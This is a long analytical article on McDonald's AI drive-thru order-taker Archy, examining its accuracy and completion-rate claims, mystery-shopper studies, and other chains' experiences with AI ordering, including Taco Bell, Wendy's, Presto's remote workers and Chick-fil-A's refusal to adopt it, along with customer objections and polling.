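Testing in fewer restaurants limits how many customers run into the earlier faults, but it fixes none of them and makes some harder to find. In 2021 Kempczinski warned of the "big leap" from ten restaurants to 14,000, with all their promotions, menus, dialects and weather. Archy's test has half as many restaurants as the 2021 test. McDonald's puts Archy's accuracy above 90 percent, according to Tech Times UK, which is better than the IBM system's published figures if it measures the same thing. The figure doesn't show whether Archy reaches the 95 percent that McDonald's wanted last time.

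## How accurate and how fast is the new system?

The two 90 percent figures for Archy measure different things. In June, McFranchisee said that "90% of orders" had been "completed without human escalations", ABC News reported. That is a completion rate, so it includes orders that Archy finished but got wrong. The figure McDonald's gave investors in September was for accuracy.

Reporters worded the September claim slightly differently. Durbin gave "a 90% accuracy rate", while Constantin, citing Restaurant Dive, wrote that Archy had been more than 90 percent accurate in early tests. PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026) put it at "above 90%" and noted that nobody had audited the figure. According to Tech Times UK, McDonald's also told the personal finance site Moneywise that Archy was taking live orders with this accuracy, so the figure seems to come from real orders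 rather than laboratory tests.

None of these reports says whether McDonald's measured accuracy by the order in the till or the food in the bag, or whether it counted orders that employees finished. Kempczinski had already put accuracy at roughly 90 percent in June, so the September figure could reflect an improvement of several points or none.

A single accuracy figure for two languages can also hide a large difference between them. If one in ten customers orders in Spanish, Archy could get 92 percent of English orders right and only 72 percent of Spanish ones and still be 90 percent accurate overall. McDonald's has not published separate figures for English and Spanish.

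### What 90 percent means for 1,000 orders

Suppose 1,000 drivers order from Archy. It hands 100 of the orders to employees and finishes the other 900, but 5 percent of those 900, or 45 orders, are wrong. If the employees make no mistakes with their 100, the results look like this:

| Measure | Orders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Archy finished the order (completion rate) | 900 of 1,000 | 90% |
| Archy got it right, out of the orders it finished | 855 of 900 | 95% |
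| Archy finished the order and got it right | 855 of 1,000 | 85.5% |
| The order was right in the end, whoever finished it | 955 of 1,000 | 95.5% |

A company could call any of the last three figures "accuracy". Whether this imaginary Archy reached the 95 percent that McDonald's wanted from the IBM system would depend on which figure the company chose. Customers care most about the last figure, because they want the right food and may not mind who entered the order. A franchisee needs the third figure to decide whether an employee can take off the headset.

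The last figure also depends on the employees' accuracy. If they got only 88 of their 100 orders right, the total would fall from 955 to 943.

The two published claims can't be combined into one result because it's unclear which orders the accuracy figure covers. Suppose Archy's completion rate and accuracy are both exactly 90 percent, and employees make no mistakes. If the accuracy figure covers only the orders Archy completed, 90 customers in 1,000 get a wrong order. If it covers every order, including those employees completed, 100 do. If it means the share of all orders that Archy both completed and got right, nobody gets a wrong order, which is hard to believe.

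A restaurant can even raise its completion rate while giving customers worse service. Suppose the designers change Archy so that it hands over 50 of every 1,000 orders to staff instead of 100. The extra 50 orders it now keeps are difficult, and it gets half of them wrong. The completion rate rises from 90 to 95 percent, but the number of correct orders falls from 955 to 930. McFranchisee's figure would therefore be weak evidence of Archy's quality even if McDonald's confirmed it.

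### How errors add up across an order

Accuracy also depends on how many items people order. If a system gets each item right with probability *p*, and mistakes on different items are independent, it gets a whole order of *n* items right with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Items in the order | 98% accuracy per item | 99% accuracy per item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99% |
| 2 | 96% | 98% |
| 5 | 90% | 95% |
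| 10 | 82% | 90% |

If the system gets 98 percent of items right, about one in ten five-item orders will contain a mistake. Raising the share of fully correct five-item orders from 90 to 95 percent would mean halving the error rate, from two items in a hundred to one.

The same software would therefore score better at a restaurant that sells many single coffees than at one that gets many large family orders. McDonald's has not published the order sizes in its test, and the result could change as Archy moves to other restaurants, even if the software stays the same.

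A noisy engine or a second voice in the car can cause several mistakes in the same order, so mistakes aren't independent and the table is somewhat too pessimistic. At 98 percent accuracy per item, 1,000 five-item orders contain 100 wrong items. If the mistakes are independent, about 96 orders have at least one wrong item. If the mistakes all fall in orders where every item is wrong, only 20 orders are affected. The real number is probably somewhere in between. Clustered mistakes also make an order-taker easier to supervise, because an employee is more likely to notice a conversation that has gone completely wrong.

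McDonald's figure is presumably for whole orders. If Archy got 90 percent of individual items right, it would get only 59 percent of five-item orders right, and the company would be unlikely to present that to investors.

### Could five restaurants have reached a million transactions?

McFranchisee claimed more than a million transactions, which would be an average of more than 200,000 at each of the five restaurants. McDonald's had not confirmed the claim, according to The Washington Times.

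Estrada's worldwide figures work out to about 1,520 customers per restaurant a day, including those at the counter. If the drive-thru's share of customers matches its 70 percent share of US sales, about 1,065 of them use it. This estimate relies on a worldwide average and counts customers rather than orders, so the actual number of drive-thru orders at a given restaurant could be much higher or lower.

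| Assumption | Drive-thru orders per restaurant per day | Time for five restaurants to reach a million |
|---|---|---|
| Average restaurant, one customer per order | 1,065 | About 6 months |
| Average restaurant, two customers per order | 530 | About a year |
| Restaurant twice as busy, one customer per order | 2,130 | About 3 months |

All three estimates assume that Archy took every drive-thru order from the first day, which is unlikely in a test. The middle estimate, six months, would mean the test started by late November 2025, which is quite possible because McDonald's had been working with Google since December 2023. If the test began only a month before the June convention, McDonald's would have needed about 31 restaurants to reach a million.

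So the claim could be true, but not of a few weeks at five ordinary restaurants. The test may have started early or included extra sites, or "transactions" may have meant something smaller than an order, such as each item that Archy added or removed.

If the sample really was a million orders, the margin of error on the 90 percent completion rate is less than a tenth of a percentage point. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which orders McFranchisee's figure includes or how typical the restaurants were.

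### What the mystery shoppers found

The most useful outside figures on AI order-takers come from Intouch Insight, a company that sends mystery shoppers to fast-food restaurants to pose as customers and report on their visits. Its *25th Annual Drive-Thru Study* (2025) covered 165 visits to each of 13 US chains, made at various times of day in June and July 2025. MediaPost reported that the shoppers placed another 120 orders with AI at three chains that were introducing it.

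| | AI orders | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Order accuracy | 83% | 87% |
| Average service time | 3 min 53 s | 4 min 15 s |
| Shopper had to repeat something | 34% | 22% |

The accuracy figures are from Tech Times UK, the service times from Intouch Insight and the repeats from Restaurant Dive. Restaurant Dive put the time saved at 21 seconds; the one-second difference is probably due to rounding.

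The AI got 83 percent of 120 orders right, so about 20 were wrong. With so few orders, the margin of error puts the true rate between roughly 76 and 90 percent, a range that includes the benchmark. If AI and the average drive-thru were equally accurate, a gap of four points or more would still occur about one time in five. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI makes more mistakes, but much better evidence that customers have to repeat themselves more often, because a gap of 12 points would rarely arise by chance.

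Accuracy may depend more on the chain than on whether AI or an employee takes the order. The benchmark covers all 13 chains, and their accuracy varies widely. Intouch Insight (2025) put Dutch Bros, a drive-thru coffee chain, at 96 percent and second-placed Burger King and Wendy's at 88. The AI orders came from only three chains. If those three also make more mistakes than average when an employee takes the order, errors caused by the kitchen or a complicated menu would be wrongly attributed to the AI. Comparing AI and human orders within each chain would solve this problem.

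A year earlier, Intouch Insight (2024) had found the opposite, reporting 95 percent accuracy when shoppers believed they had spoken to an AI. ConsumerAffairs' *Fast food drive-thrus are getting so good* reports that only 4 percent of the orders in that study involved AI, which would be fewer than 90 orders if the study was the same size as the 2025 one. Shoppers could also have mistaken a good AI for a person or a bored employee for an AI, which would put orders in the wrong group. The drop from 95 to 83 percent in a year more likely reflects small samples and a different method than a sudden decline in the technology.

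### Why Archy's figure can't be compared with the study's

McDonald's 90 percent figure is hard to compare with the 83 percent in Intouch Insight's study. Tech Times UK compares the two, but notes that they come from different systems and methods. Intouch Insight's shoppers also visited almost a year before McDonald's announced Archy, and AI models improved considerably in that time.

The figures probably differ most in what they cover. Mystery shoppers drive away with the food, so their accuracy figure presumably includes mistakes by the kitchen and whoever packs the bag. The study also counted as AI orders all those that "included an interaction" with AI, in Restaurant Dive's words. That would include orders an employee finished, so the 83 percent is closest to the last row of the table of 1,000 orders. McDonald's figure may cover only what Archy entered in the till.

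McDonald's own record with human order-takers is a better starting point. In Intouch Insight's six-year averages, reported by Fortune (2025), McDonald's tied with Burger King for second place at 88 percent accuracy, behind Chick-fil-A at 92. Some McDonald's restaurants used IBM's system for part of that time, but too few to affect the average much. McDonald's probably did slightly worse in the 2025 study, since it wasn't among the five most accurate chains, the lowest of which scored 87 percent.

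Whether Archy beats the chain's average of 88 percent depends on how McDonald's measured accuracy. Suppose Archy scored 91 percent. If McDonald's checked the food in the bag, Archy is three points better than average. But if it checked only the order in the till, even a fairly careful kitchen could make enough mistakes to put Archy behind. If the kitchen prepared, say, 95 percent of orders as entered, customers would get the right food about 86 percent of the time (0.91 × 0.95), two points below average.

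### Is AI ordering faster?

The evidence on speed is more consistent. Intouch Insight found AI orders to be 29 seconds faster than average in 2024 and 21 seconds faster in its 2025 annual study. Its separate *Emerging Experiences 2025 Study* covered 360 visits to nine chains, divided among AI drive-thrus, mobile orders and kiosks. In that study, AI drive-thrus were 12 seconds faster than traditional ones, according to YCharts' *Kiosks, Apps, and AI*.

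None of the three compared AI with employees at the same restaurants. Taco Bell, which uses AI ordering widely, was also the fastest chain in the 2025 annual study, with an average total time of 4 minutes 16 seconds. If many of the AI orders came from fast chains, part of the time saved is due to the chain rather than the AI.

Drive-thrus in general have also become faster. Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study 2026* (2026), based on 2,145 visits to 13 chains, found an average visit of 5 minutes 24 seconds, the shortest since 2018. It also found that service time, from the start of the order to the handover of the food, had fallen by 10.3 seconds in a year. That would bring average service time down to about 4 minutes 5 seconds. An AI lane that still took 3 minutes 53 seconds, as in 2025, would now be only 12 seconds faster than average. The study also covers AI ordering, but these figures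 are for drive-thrus of every kind.

Saving 21 seconds cuts service time by about 8 percent, but it doesn't necessarily let a restaurant serve 8 percent more cars, because the slowest stage limits how many cars can get through the lane. If drivers are already waiting for fries, taking their orders faster only moves the queue from the speaker to the window.

The time saved could still outweigh the time lost to extra mistakes. Saving 21 seconds on each of 100 orders adds up to 35 minutes. If the AI also gets four more of those orders wrong, as the 2025 figures suggest, each mistake would have to take up almost nine minutes of the restaurant's time to cancel the gain. Few corrections at the window take that long. But a customer who finds the wrong burger at home loses far more than 21 seconds.

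Some of the speed may also come from rushing customers. One shopper told Intouch Insight that the AI "kept asking every few seconds" what they wanted while they were reading the menu, and that this felt like pressure.

McDonald's has not published a service time for Archy. The pauses in the June video suggest it doesn't respond instantly, but a human order-taker also needs time to find the right button.

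### What a fair comparison with employees would need

Durbin reports that Kempczinski told investors customers have responded well to Archy because it helps make their orders more accurate. That is a comparison with employees, but McDonald's has published no figures for employees at the test restaurants.

McDonald's could test this by randomly assigning either Archy or employees to take orders at the same restaurant each day, or for each block of a few hours. Both would then face the same menu, microphones, kitchen and accents. Comparing the five test restaurants with the national average would be much less reliable, since McDonald's may have picked restaurants with unusually good crews.

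For every order in the sample, someone outside McDonald's and Google would then compare a recording of the conversation with the order entered in the till, and that order with the food in the bag. This would separate the order-taker's mistakes from the kitchen's. The reviewer would also have to apply the same rules to both sides, for instance on whether a missing straw or the wrong sauce makes an order wrong.

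Orders that Archy transfers to an employee must still be counted in Archy's group. Otherwise, transferring every difficult order could improve its score, while employees in the other group had to take every order. The results should also include drivers who give up and leave. The two customers in the best-known IBM videos drove away, so checking only the food handed over would have missed both failures.

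If employees get 88 percent of orders right and Archy gets 91 percent, a test with about 1,600 orders from each would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Intouch Insight's 120 AI orders were far too few. By the estimate of 1,065 orders a day per restaurant, five restaurants take 3,200 drive-thru orders in less than a day, but the comparison should run for several weeks to cover weekends, bad weather and new promotions. Measuring accuracy separately for English, Spanish or large family orders would require about 1,600 employee orders and 1,600 Archy orders in each group.

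## What happened when other chains tried this?

Other fast-food chains have used AI order-takers in far more restaurants than McDonald's has in its test of Archy. In the summer of 2026, WIRED cited early data from Intouch Insight showing that about 6 percent of US fast-food restaurants had an AI order-taker at the drive-thru, up from 4 percent in 2024. Taco Bell slowed its rollout and then expanded it, while Wendy's continued its own. Presto, which supplies several smaller chains, turned out to depend on workers in Asia. Chick-fil-A decided to keep having people take orders.

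### Taco Bell

By July 2026, Taco Bell was using AI to take orders at more than 890 US restaurants in 38 states, over a tenth of its US locations. The software comes from Omilia, an AI company that has worked with the chain since 2023. According to Restaurant Dive, it tracks each restaurant's stock and promotions and uses small language models tuned for noisy drive-thru lanes. Omilia also promises conversation with no delay in its press release, but none of the voice systems in the 2026 speed tests achieved that.

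Fortune (2024) reported that Taco Bell's AI was taking orders at just over 100 restaurants in 13 states. Company officials credited it with more accurate orders, shorter waits and higher profits. In March 2025 Taco Bell's parent company, Yum Brands, began working with the chipmaker Nvidia on another system. By August about 500 restaurants had AI ordering, and Yum was slowing the rollout.

Taco Bell customers had complained about errors, delays and unsettling conversations, according to Briefly's *Taco Bell Reconsiders Voice AI Strategy at the Drive-Through*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Others played pranks, and one man recorded himself ordering 18,000 cups of water. Roth notes in *Chatbots at the drive-thru are just the beginning* that people recommend outrageous orders as a way to get past the AI to an employee. This works only if the system escalates orders it can't handle,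 and customers shouldn't need to do it. White Castle has an AI called Julia at 12 percent of its restaurants, and customers there can ask for a person at any time.

Taco Bell's rethink was largely about when and where to use the AI, although the order for 18,000 waters made the headlines. Dane Mathews, its chief digital and technology officer, told the Journal that the chain would coach its teams: "at your restaurant, at these times, we recommend you use voice AI". At other times it would advise them to monitor the AI closely and "jump in as necessary". Busy restaurants with long queues might need a person to take the orders. A limit on quantities would block another order like the one for the waters, but it wouldn't help a restaurant where the AI can't keep up at lunchtime.

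Less than a year before Taco Bell announced the 890 restaurants, many people thought its rethink meant it was pulling back from AI ordering. Gizmodo's headline was *Taco Bell Says ‘No Más’ to AI Drive-Thru Experiment*. McGraw Hill's *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru* (2025), a page for business students, concluded that for the moment ordering "looks like a task only people can handle".

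Taco Bell's figures of 500 and 890 restaurants may refer to different systems. Restaurant Dive links the 500 to Nvidia's system and the 890 to Omilia's, while Briefly gives 500 as the total for all of Taco Bell's AI ordering since 2023. Taco Bell may have added AI ordering at nearly 400 more restaurants, or it may have switched some restaurants from Nvidia's software to Omilia's. If it switched many of them, Nvidia's software was probably part of the problem in 2025. Taco Bell told Restaurant Dive that it still works with Nvidia.

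The company has described its own results mostly in general terms. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* reported early signs of lower staff turnover, with sales "on par or better", but both claims came from Omilia.

In Intouch Insight's *Emerging Experiences 2025 Study*, which used mystery shoppers, employees intervened in 30 percent of the AI orders at Taco Bell, according to The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion*. The shoppers placed 120 AI orders at three chains, and the percentages fit an even split of 40 each. That would mean 12 interventions at Taco Bell, so the true rate could plausibly be between 18 and 45 percent. The study also predates most of the current rollout.

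### Wendy's

Wendy's is the closest comparison for Archy because Google supplies both systems. Wendy's system, FreshAI, started in 2023 in Columbus, Ohio. The chain chose generative AI because customers speak casually and change their food in so many ways. The company counts more than 200 billion ways to order a Dave's Double burger. Roth adds that the system had to learn the chain's vocabulary, such as "JBC" for a junior bacon cheeseburger.

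In late 2023, when FreshAI was in use at four company-owned restaurants, Wendy's announced that the system's "accuracy" had averaged 86 percent. The company defined this as the share of orders FreshAI handled without an employee stepping in, so it was a completion rate. Roth's column, like much of the coverage, reports the figure as the share of orders FreshAI got right.

FreshAI also seemed fast. Kell (2024), in *Inside Wendy’s drive-thru AI that makes ordering fast food even faster*, reported that service in the first test was 22 seconds quicker than the regional average, and that 36 company restaurants had the system by October 2024. Like the speed figures from Intouch Insight, the 22-second figure doesn't compare AI and employees at the same restaurants.

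It is unclear how many Wendy's restaurants now use FreshAI. Restaurant Business' *Wendy's is expanding its drive-thru AI test* put the number at more than 100 in early 2025, when Wendy's reported early gains in sales and labour efficiency and planned to reach at least 500 by the end of the year. Wendy's said in an update that year, *Transforming the Ordering Experience*, that FreshAI had spread from two states to the whole country and was processing "tens of thousands of orders daily". Hong (2026) reports in *Fast-food execs keep pushing for more AI systems* that Wendy's was still using it in July 2026, but gives no count. Wendy's doesn't seem to have announced that it reached 500, which is weak evidence that it fell short, since companies usually publicise the targets they meet.

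Mystery shoppers got worse results from Wendy's FreshAI than the company had reported. Employees intervened in 33 percent of the shoppers' roughly 40 orders, compared with 14 percent by Wendy's own count in 2023. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because a true rate of 14 percent would produce 13 or more interventions in 40 orders well under 1 percent of the time. Only 23 percent of the shoppers found the conversation "easy and smooth", compared with 57 percent at Taco Bell.

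A likelier reason is that the 86 percent came from four restaurants in the company's home town, where its technology and operations teams had spent thousands of hours watching and talking to crews and customers. Later restaurants got less attention and probably had customers with a wider range of accents and habits. The shoppers may also have counted small interventions that Wendy's ignored, such as an employee answering one question. The 86 percent didn't predict what shoppers found two years later, although Wendy's had expected it to rise. McFranchisee's 90 percent figure for Archy is the same kind of number, from a test of about the same size.

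### Presto and its remote workers

Presto sells an AI order-taker called Presto Voice. Roth lists Checkers, Rally's, Carl's Jr., Hardee's and Dairy Queen among the chains that use it. When Presto first installed its own version of the software, people in the Philippines and India entered every customer's order, according to *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets.

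Presto's software converted the driver's speech to text and displayed it to a worker abroad, who entered the order. The software then converted the confirmation to speech, so a driver would have had little reason to suspect that a person was involved. Presto had designed this version so that it couldn't process an order without a worker.

| Version of Presto Voice | In use from | Orders that needed a remote worker |
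|---|---|---|
| Software from another company, Hi Auto | November 2021 at the latest | Some; the SEC gives no share |
| Presto's own, original version | September 2022 | All |
| Presto's own, advanced version (pilot) | June 2023 | About 70% |

Presto told investors that its product eliminated "human order taking" and that more than 95 percent of orders went through without intervention. That rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff. In January 2023 one executive objected that Presto was publishing the figure "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". Even counting only staff interventions, the rate was too high. Presto later disclosed that its own technology averaged 85 percent and that only certain restaurants reached 95.

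At that average, restaurant employees would have stayed out of 850 of every 1,000 orders, but the original version of the AI would have completed none of the 1,000 by itself. A restaurant owner might be satisfied with this, since a worker in Manila frees the employee at the headset just as well as software does. An investor would be less satisfied, because each new restaurant needs more workers and the business can't grow as cheaply as a software company.

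Presto explained its use of remote workers in filings between October and December 2023, after it learned that the SEC was investigating. In January 2025, the SEC ordered the company to stop violating securities law. According to the SEC's summary (2025), Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings, and it paid no civil penalty because it had cooperated and begun to correct its statements. The charges concerned what Presto told investors, and the SEC did not rule that a company must tell drivers when a remote worker enters their order.

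By then Presto had tried removing the workers. Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes* describes a 2024 test called Pure AI. Presto's new chief executive believed that the workers stepped in so often that the AI never had to handle unusual orders and couldn't learn from them. McDonald's had a similar problem in 2021, when its crews took over at the first pause. Presto warned restaurants in the test that the AI would probably make more mistakes before it improved, and their customers would have to put up with them.

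Presto had setbacks in 2024 but has since partly recovered. Del Taco, a customer, rolled back its AI test that year, and Nasdaq suspended trading in Presto's shares in August. But in 2026 Dairy Queen chose Presto for dozens of drive-thrus in the US and Canada, according to Roth's *Dairy Queen is putting an AI chatbot in its drive-thrus*. WIRED reports that the rollout covers 25 states and that Dairy Queen eventually wants the system in all its restaurants. Fox News' *Dairy Queen's new drive-thrus without humans spark backlash by frustrated customers* reports that order accuracy improved in pilot tests. It is unclear how often remote workers still help.

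The case also affects how to read other suppliers' figures, including Archy's. Taken literally, McFranchisee's 90 percent for Archy excludes any order that a remote worker helped with, but a restaurant owner wouldn't necessarily notice someone correcting orders from elsewhere. Nothing suggests that McDonald's or Google uses remote workers for Archy. Anyone reporting a completion rate should still say whether it accounts for everyone who can change an order or only the restaurant's staff.

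### Chick-fil-A

Chick-fil-A has ruled out AI order-takers. Its chief executive, Andrew Cathy, told CNBC in October 2026 that "we really want that hospitality to be human to human". *Who's taking your fast food order?* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company calls its approach "human plus" and is exploring AI behind the scenes. Cathy's argument is about hospitality rather than accuracy or cost, so making the AI more accurate wouldn't address it.

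Chick-fil-A also runs its drive-thrus differently from McDonald's, sending employees along the line of cars with tablets to take orders face to face. These employees can take several orders at once, while a fixed speaker serves one car at a time, so replacing them with an AI at a speaker could slow the queue even if the AI talks quickly. At McDonald's, drivers usually hear the order taker only through a speaker, so replacing that person with AI would remove less human contact.

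Alex Susskind, a Cornell University professor who studies restaurant operations, told Sataua that employees outside make a long wait easier to tolerate. This may matter more at Chick-fil-A, which is known for its long queues, than at a quieter restaurant. Keeping several employees in the lane also makes more sense when there are enough cars to keep them busy.

Chick-fil-A doesn't object to automation in general. *Chick-fil-A Says AI Won't Be Taking Your Drive-Thru Order* (Giacomazzo, 2026) describes the chain's restaurant in McDonough, Georgia, where the kitchen sits above four drive-thru lanes. A conveyor can deliver an order to an employee every six seconds, and the site can handle two to three times the traffic of a conventional one. Customers can order digitally without speaking to anyone, or give their order to an employee.

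The results fit Cathy's argument but don't prove it. Chick-fil-A regularly leads Intouch Insight's ratings for friendliness, and it had the best six-year average for order accuracy. But its competitors also used people for nearly all their orders in those years, so having a person take the order can't explain the lead. Training, staffing and lane design may matter more. Chick-fil-A's record shows how well people can do the job, but an average McDonald's with one employee on a headset might not match it.

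### How the cases compare

| | How often people step in | Expansion or retreat | When the AI takes orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taco Bell | 30% of shoppers' AI orders in 2025 | Slowed in 2025, then expanded | Depends on the restaurant and time of day, under the 2025 plan |
| Wendy's | 14% by its own count in 2023; 33% of shoppers' AI orders in 2025 | Expanded; current count unclear | Unclear |
| Presto | Restaurant staff on about 15% of orders in 2023; remote workers on most | Lost Del Taco, gained a larger rollout at Dairy Queen | Unclear |
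| Chick-fil-A | People take every spoken order | Never started | Never |

In the same 2025 study, employees intervened less often at Bojangles, a chicken chain with Hi Auto's system in more than 400 restaurants, than at Taco Bell and Wendy's. They stepped in on only 3 percent of AI orders. That is probably one order in 40, and the difference from the other two chains is too large to be due to chance. The Next Web's article promotes Hi Auto, but the figures come from Intouch Insight. They cover only what a shopper could notice, so they would miss a remote worker typing in corrections. The SEC found that people were assisting Hi Auto's system "to some extent" when Presto licensed it in 2021, though that may no longer be true.

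By contrast, PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) cites newer data from QSR Magazine's 2026 Drive-Thru Report, in which AI completed 40 percent of mystery shoppers' orders at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's without an employee, double the rate of the year before. That implies about 20 percent in 2025, when the other study found that AI completed 70 percent at Taco Bell and 67 percent at Wendy's. The choice of chains can't explain the gap, because the average of the three would have been about 46 percent even if Burger King's AI had failed on every order. The studies must have defined an intervention differently. Perhaps one counted any word from an employee and the other only a full takeover. The doubling is a good sign if the method stayed the same, but the 40 percent figure itself is hard to interpret.

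An intervention rate can also be low because customers have no way to reach a person. Susskind once phoned a pizzeria to order one large pizza, half pepperoni and half cheese, but its AI kept treating the order as two pizzas. He couldn't easily reach an employee, so he went there in person.

Checkers and Rally's, burger chains under one owner, reported that their AI had taken more than 11 million orders in 2026 by early December, and that the share needing an employee had halved since January. Their announcement doesn't give the actual percentages, so the share could have fallen from 60 to 30 percent or from 10 to 5. The system can also switch between English and Spanish within one order.

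Most of the retreats came before 2026. McDonald's and Del Taco ended or cut back their tests in 2024, and Taco Bell slowed its rollout in 2025. In 2026 Taco Bell and Dairy Queen announced larger rollouts, and Rally's and Checkers plan to have AI at more than 360 drive-thrus by the end of March 2027. This pattern would make sense if the technology had improved. Michael Schatzberg, whose investment firm sold its early stakes in AI drive-thru companies, told WIRED that companies can now fix many of the old problems, although his firm has since partnered with another supplier. But expansion shows only that a chain expects to benefit, and a chain can profit from an AI that sells more drinks even if it makes as many mistakes as before.

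Only Taco Bell, of the four, has published a policy on when to use the AI, and judging by its order count, the AI seems to have been off much of the time. According to an article that McGraw Hill cites, the AI had taken two million orders by August 2025. Even if all of those orders came from the 100 or so restaurants that had AI in July 2024, each would have averaged only about 50 a day over the next 13 months. The count may leave out orders that employees finished, but a busy drive-thru takes hundreds a day. Checkers and Rally's average at least 100 AI orders a day per restaurant, assuming fewer than 360 of their restaurants now have AI. Hi Auto claims more than 100 million orders a year at roughly 1,000 restaurants, or about 270 a day at each, so its AI seems to run for most of the day.

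Using the AI only at suitable times is sensible, but it makes the results look better than they would over a full day. If a restaurant turns the AI off for the lunch rush, the AI's completion rate and speed reflect only the quieter hours, when there are fewer cars and crews have time to help. The restaurant also still needs someone to take orders during the rush. McDonald's has not said whether Archy takes orders during the lunch rush at its five test restaurants.

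## Why did customers object, and how many share the objection?

Many of the people who objected to Archy in June 2026 said they would rather order from a person. A majority of Americans probably share that preference, but far fewer seem to hold it strongly. In a YouGov poll about drive-thrus, 55 percent preferred a human order-taker and only 4 percent preferred an AI. In surveys that asked whether people would be comfortable ordering from an AI, at least half of respondents said they would.

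### The reaction in June

McFranchisee's post about Archy, reproduced by Guessing Headlights, appeared on X on 3 June, two days after McDonald's launched its new strategy. Much of the backlash consisted of replies to that post. ABC News called the reaction largely negative but gave no count of the critics or of the few people who liked the idea.

Other outlets presented the replies as the view of customers in general. IBTimes UK's *McDonald's AI Order Trials* put "outrage" in its headline and called the public's reception hostile, based on a handful of comments. Some comments appeared in several articles. A reply beginning "No one wants this" is in both IBTimes UK and The Post Millennial. IBTimes UK also quotes one person who hates the AI at Wendy's and "another user" who hates ordering kiosks, but Guessing Headlights prints both quotations as parts of one reply.

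Replies to a post are a poor sample of customers, even when reporters count them correctly, because people who are annoyed are more likely to reply than people who don't care who takes their order.

Very few of the commenters can have used Archy. McDonald's has not named the five test restaurants, but FOX 9 reports that they are all in the Chicago area, so the nearest one was hundreds of miles away for most Americans. Some commenters had used other chains' systems, and one complained that "the ai drive thru at every restaurant I've been to" was bad. That comment is evidence about the AI order-takers already in use and the bad impression McDonald's has to overcome, but it doesn't show how well Archy works.

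The reply about Wendy's and the kiosks ended with "Say goodbye to customers." So far there is no sign that customers have left, or that anyone has organised a boycott over Archy. McDonald's (2026) reported that comparable sales, which cover restaurants open for more than a year, grew in every segment of its business in the quarter ending 30 June. In the US they grew by only 0.8 percent, which Fortune blamed on gas prices in its headline. US comparable sales fell by 0.2 percent in the following quarter.

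These figures can't settle the question. Less than four weeks of the second quarter came after the post, and Durbin reports that by the third quarter low-income customers were eating out less often anyway. The test is also too small to show up in national sales. Even if all five restaurants had lost half their business, US sales would have fallen by only about 0.02 percent. A larger loss would have to come from people avoiding the thousands of McDonald's restaurants that don't have Archy.

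### What people objected to

Many commenters wanted to talk to a person. "We like dealing with smiling faces," one wrote, and McFranchisee answered that employees "still smile at the cash and present window". That is accurate, since Archy replaces only the voice at the speaker. But customers also ask questions and change their minds at the speaker, so some of them particularly want a person there.

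Others feared that employees would lose their jobs. In *McDonald’s Deploying AI-Powered Drive-Thru System for Ordering Its Nauseating Foodslop*, Landymore describes this as one of the main themes of the replies. McFranchisee responded that the aim was to make employees' jobs easier and that "my employees have actually been asking for this". Better technology won't answer this objection. If Archy never made a mistake, these customers would worry more, because McDonald's would have less need for a person to back it up.

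Many also expected mistakes and a frustrating conversation, which is reasonable after the videos from the IBM test. A more accurate system would help with these objections. One commenter had a more unusual complaint, that Archy was "already messing up sales" by asking "anything else" instead of "what else", presumably thinking that the first question makes it too easy to say no.

Some of the hostility was towards machines in general. The person who hated the AI at Wendy's also hated the kiosks at three chains and expected to hate Archy. AI as a whole was unpopular at the time. *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (Angelo, 2026) describes an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters from about three months before the post. The poll found that most Americans had not been won over by AI. A March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70 percent of Americans thought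 advances in AI were likely to reduce the number of job opportunities.

YouGov's poll gives a better idea of how common each objection is, because it asked for reasons. The respondents who wouldn't choose an AI at the drive-thru gave these, and could give more than one:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| It would replace human jobs | 51% |
| Lack of human interaction | 47% |
| Dealing with AI is annoying | 38% |
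| It is likely to make mistakes | 33% |
| Other ways of ordering are better | 19% |

The most common objection was the loss of jobs, followed closely by the loss of human contact. Mistakes ranked fourth, so even a large improvement in accuracy would not address the top two objections.

People who had already used an AI at a drive-thru were instead most often concerned about mistakes, at 39 percent, and only 27 percent mentioned the lack of human interaction. They may have missed the human voice less than they expected. But people who care a lot about talking to a person may also have avoided restaurants with an AI, which would leave them out of this group.

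### The hospitality argument

McDonald's chief executive has made a point similar to the critics'. In the message that launched the new strategy, Kempczinski argued that less contact with the crew raises the standard for hospitality, and wrote that McDonald's can't ask customers to choose between hospitality and speed.

Jonathan Maze, editor-in-chief of the trade publication Restaurant Business, argued in its column on the test that a company trying to improve hospitality would be removing one opportunity for it, even if only a warm greeting. He also warned that people might think McDonald's was using AI to take away a job, whether or not that was the goal, and that this could damage its reputation "in ways the brand may not even see yet".

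The disagreement is about whether hospitality can move to another part of the visit. A drive-thru customer usually deals with an employee at the speaker, when paying and when collecting the food. If Archy takes the orders, employees won't have to listen to a headset while handling payments, and McDonald's is counting on them to be able to give the person at the window more attention. Durbin reports that the company is introducing training to encourage more pleasant interactions with customers, and that Ian Borden, the chief financial officer, would "love to see" restaurants put some of the expected savings into hospitality.

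Whether they do is up to the franchisees, who could also keep the money or use the time for something else. A friendlier moment at the window also does little for a customer who has just repeated an order three times. But the conversation Archy replaces is often not very hospitable. Jerry Jacobs, a Wharton professor of sociology and management, told Hong that employees get tired, make mistakes and often have to follow rigid scripts.

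Maze's warning about reputation is harder to address with better service, because people who never use Archy can still form an opinion of McDonald's from the news alone, as many of the commenters in June did.

### Preferring a person and being comfortable with an AI

YouGov surveyed 1,203 US adults online between 23 December 2024 and 1 January 2025 and weighted the results to represent the adult population. It asked how they would prefer to order at a drive-thru. 55 percent chose a person, 4 percent chose an AI, 20 percent preferred to order online and collect the food at the drive-thru, and 21 percent had no preference. The poll is independent in the sense that YouGov sells surveys, not restaurant technology. Its main weakness is that it is almost two years old and predates Archy's public debut by 17 months.

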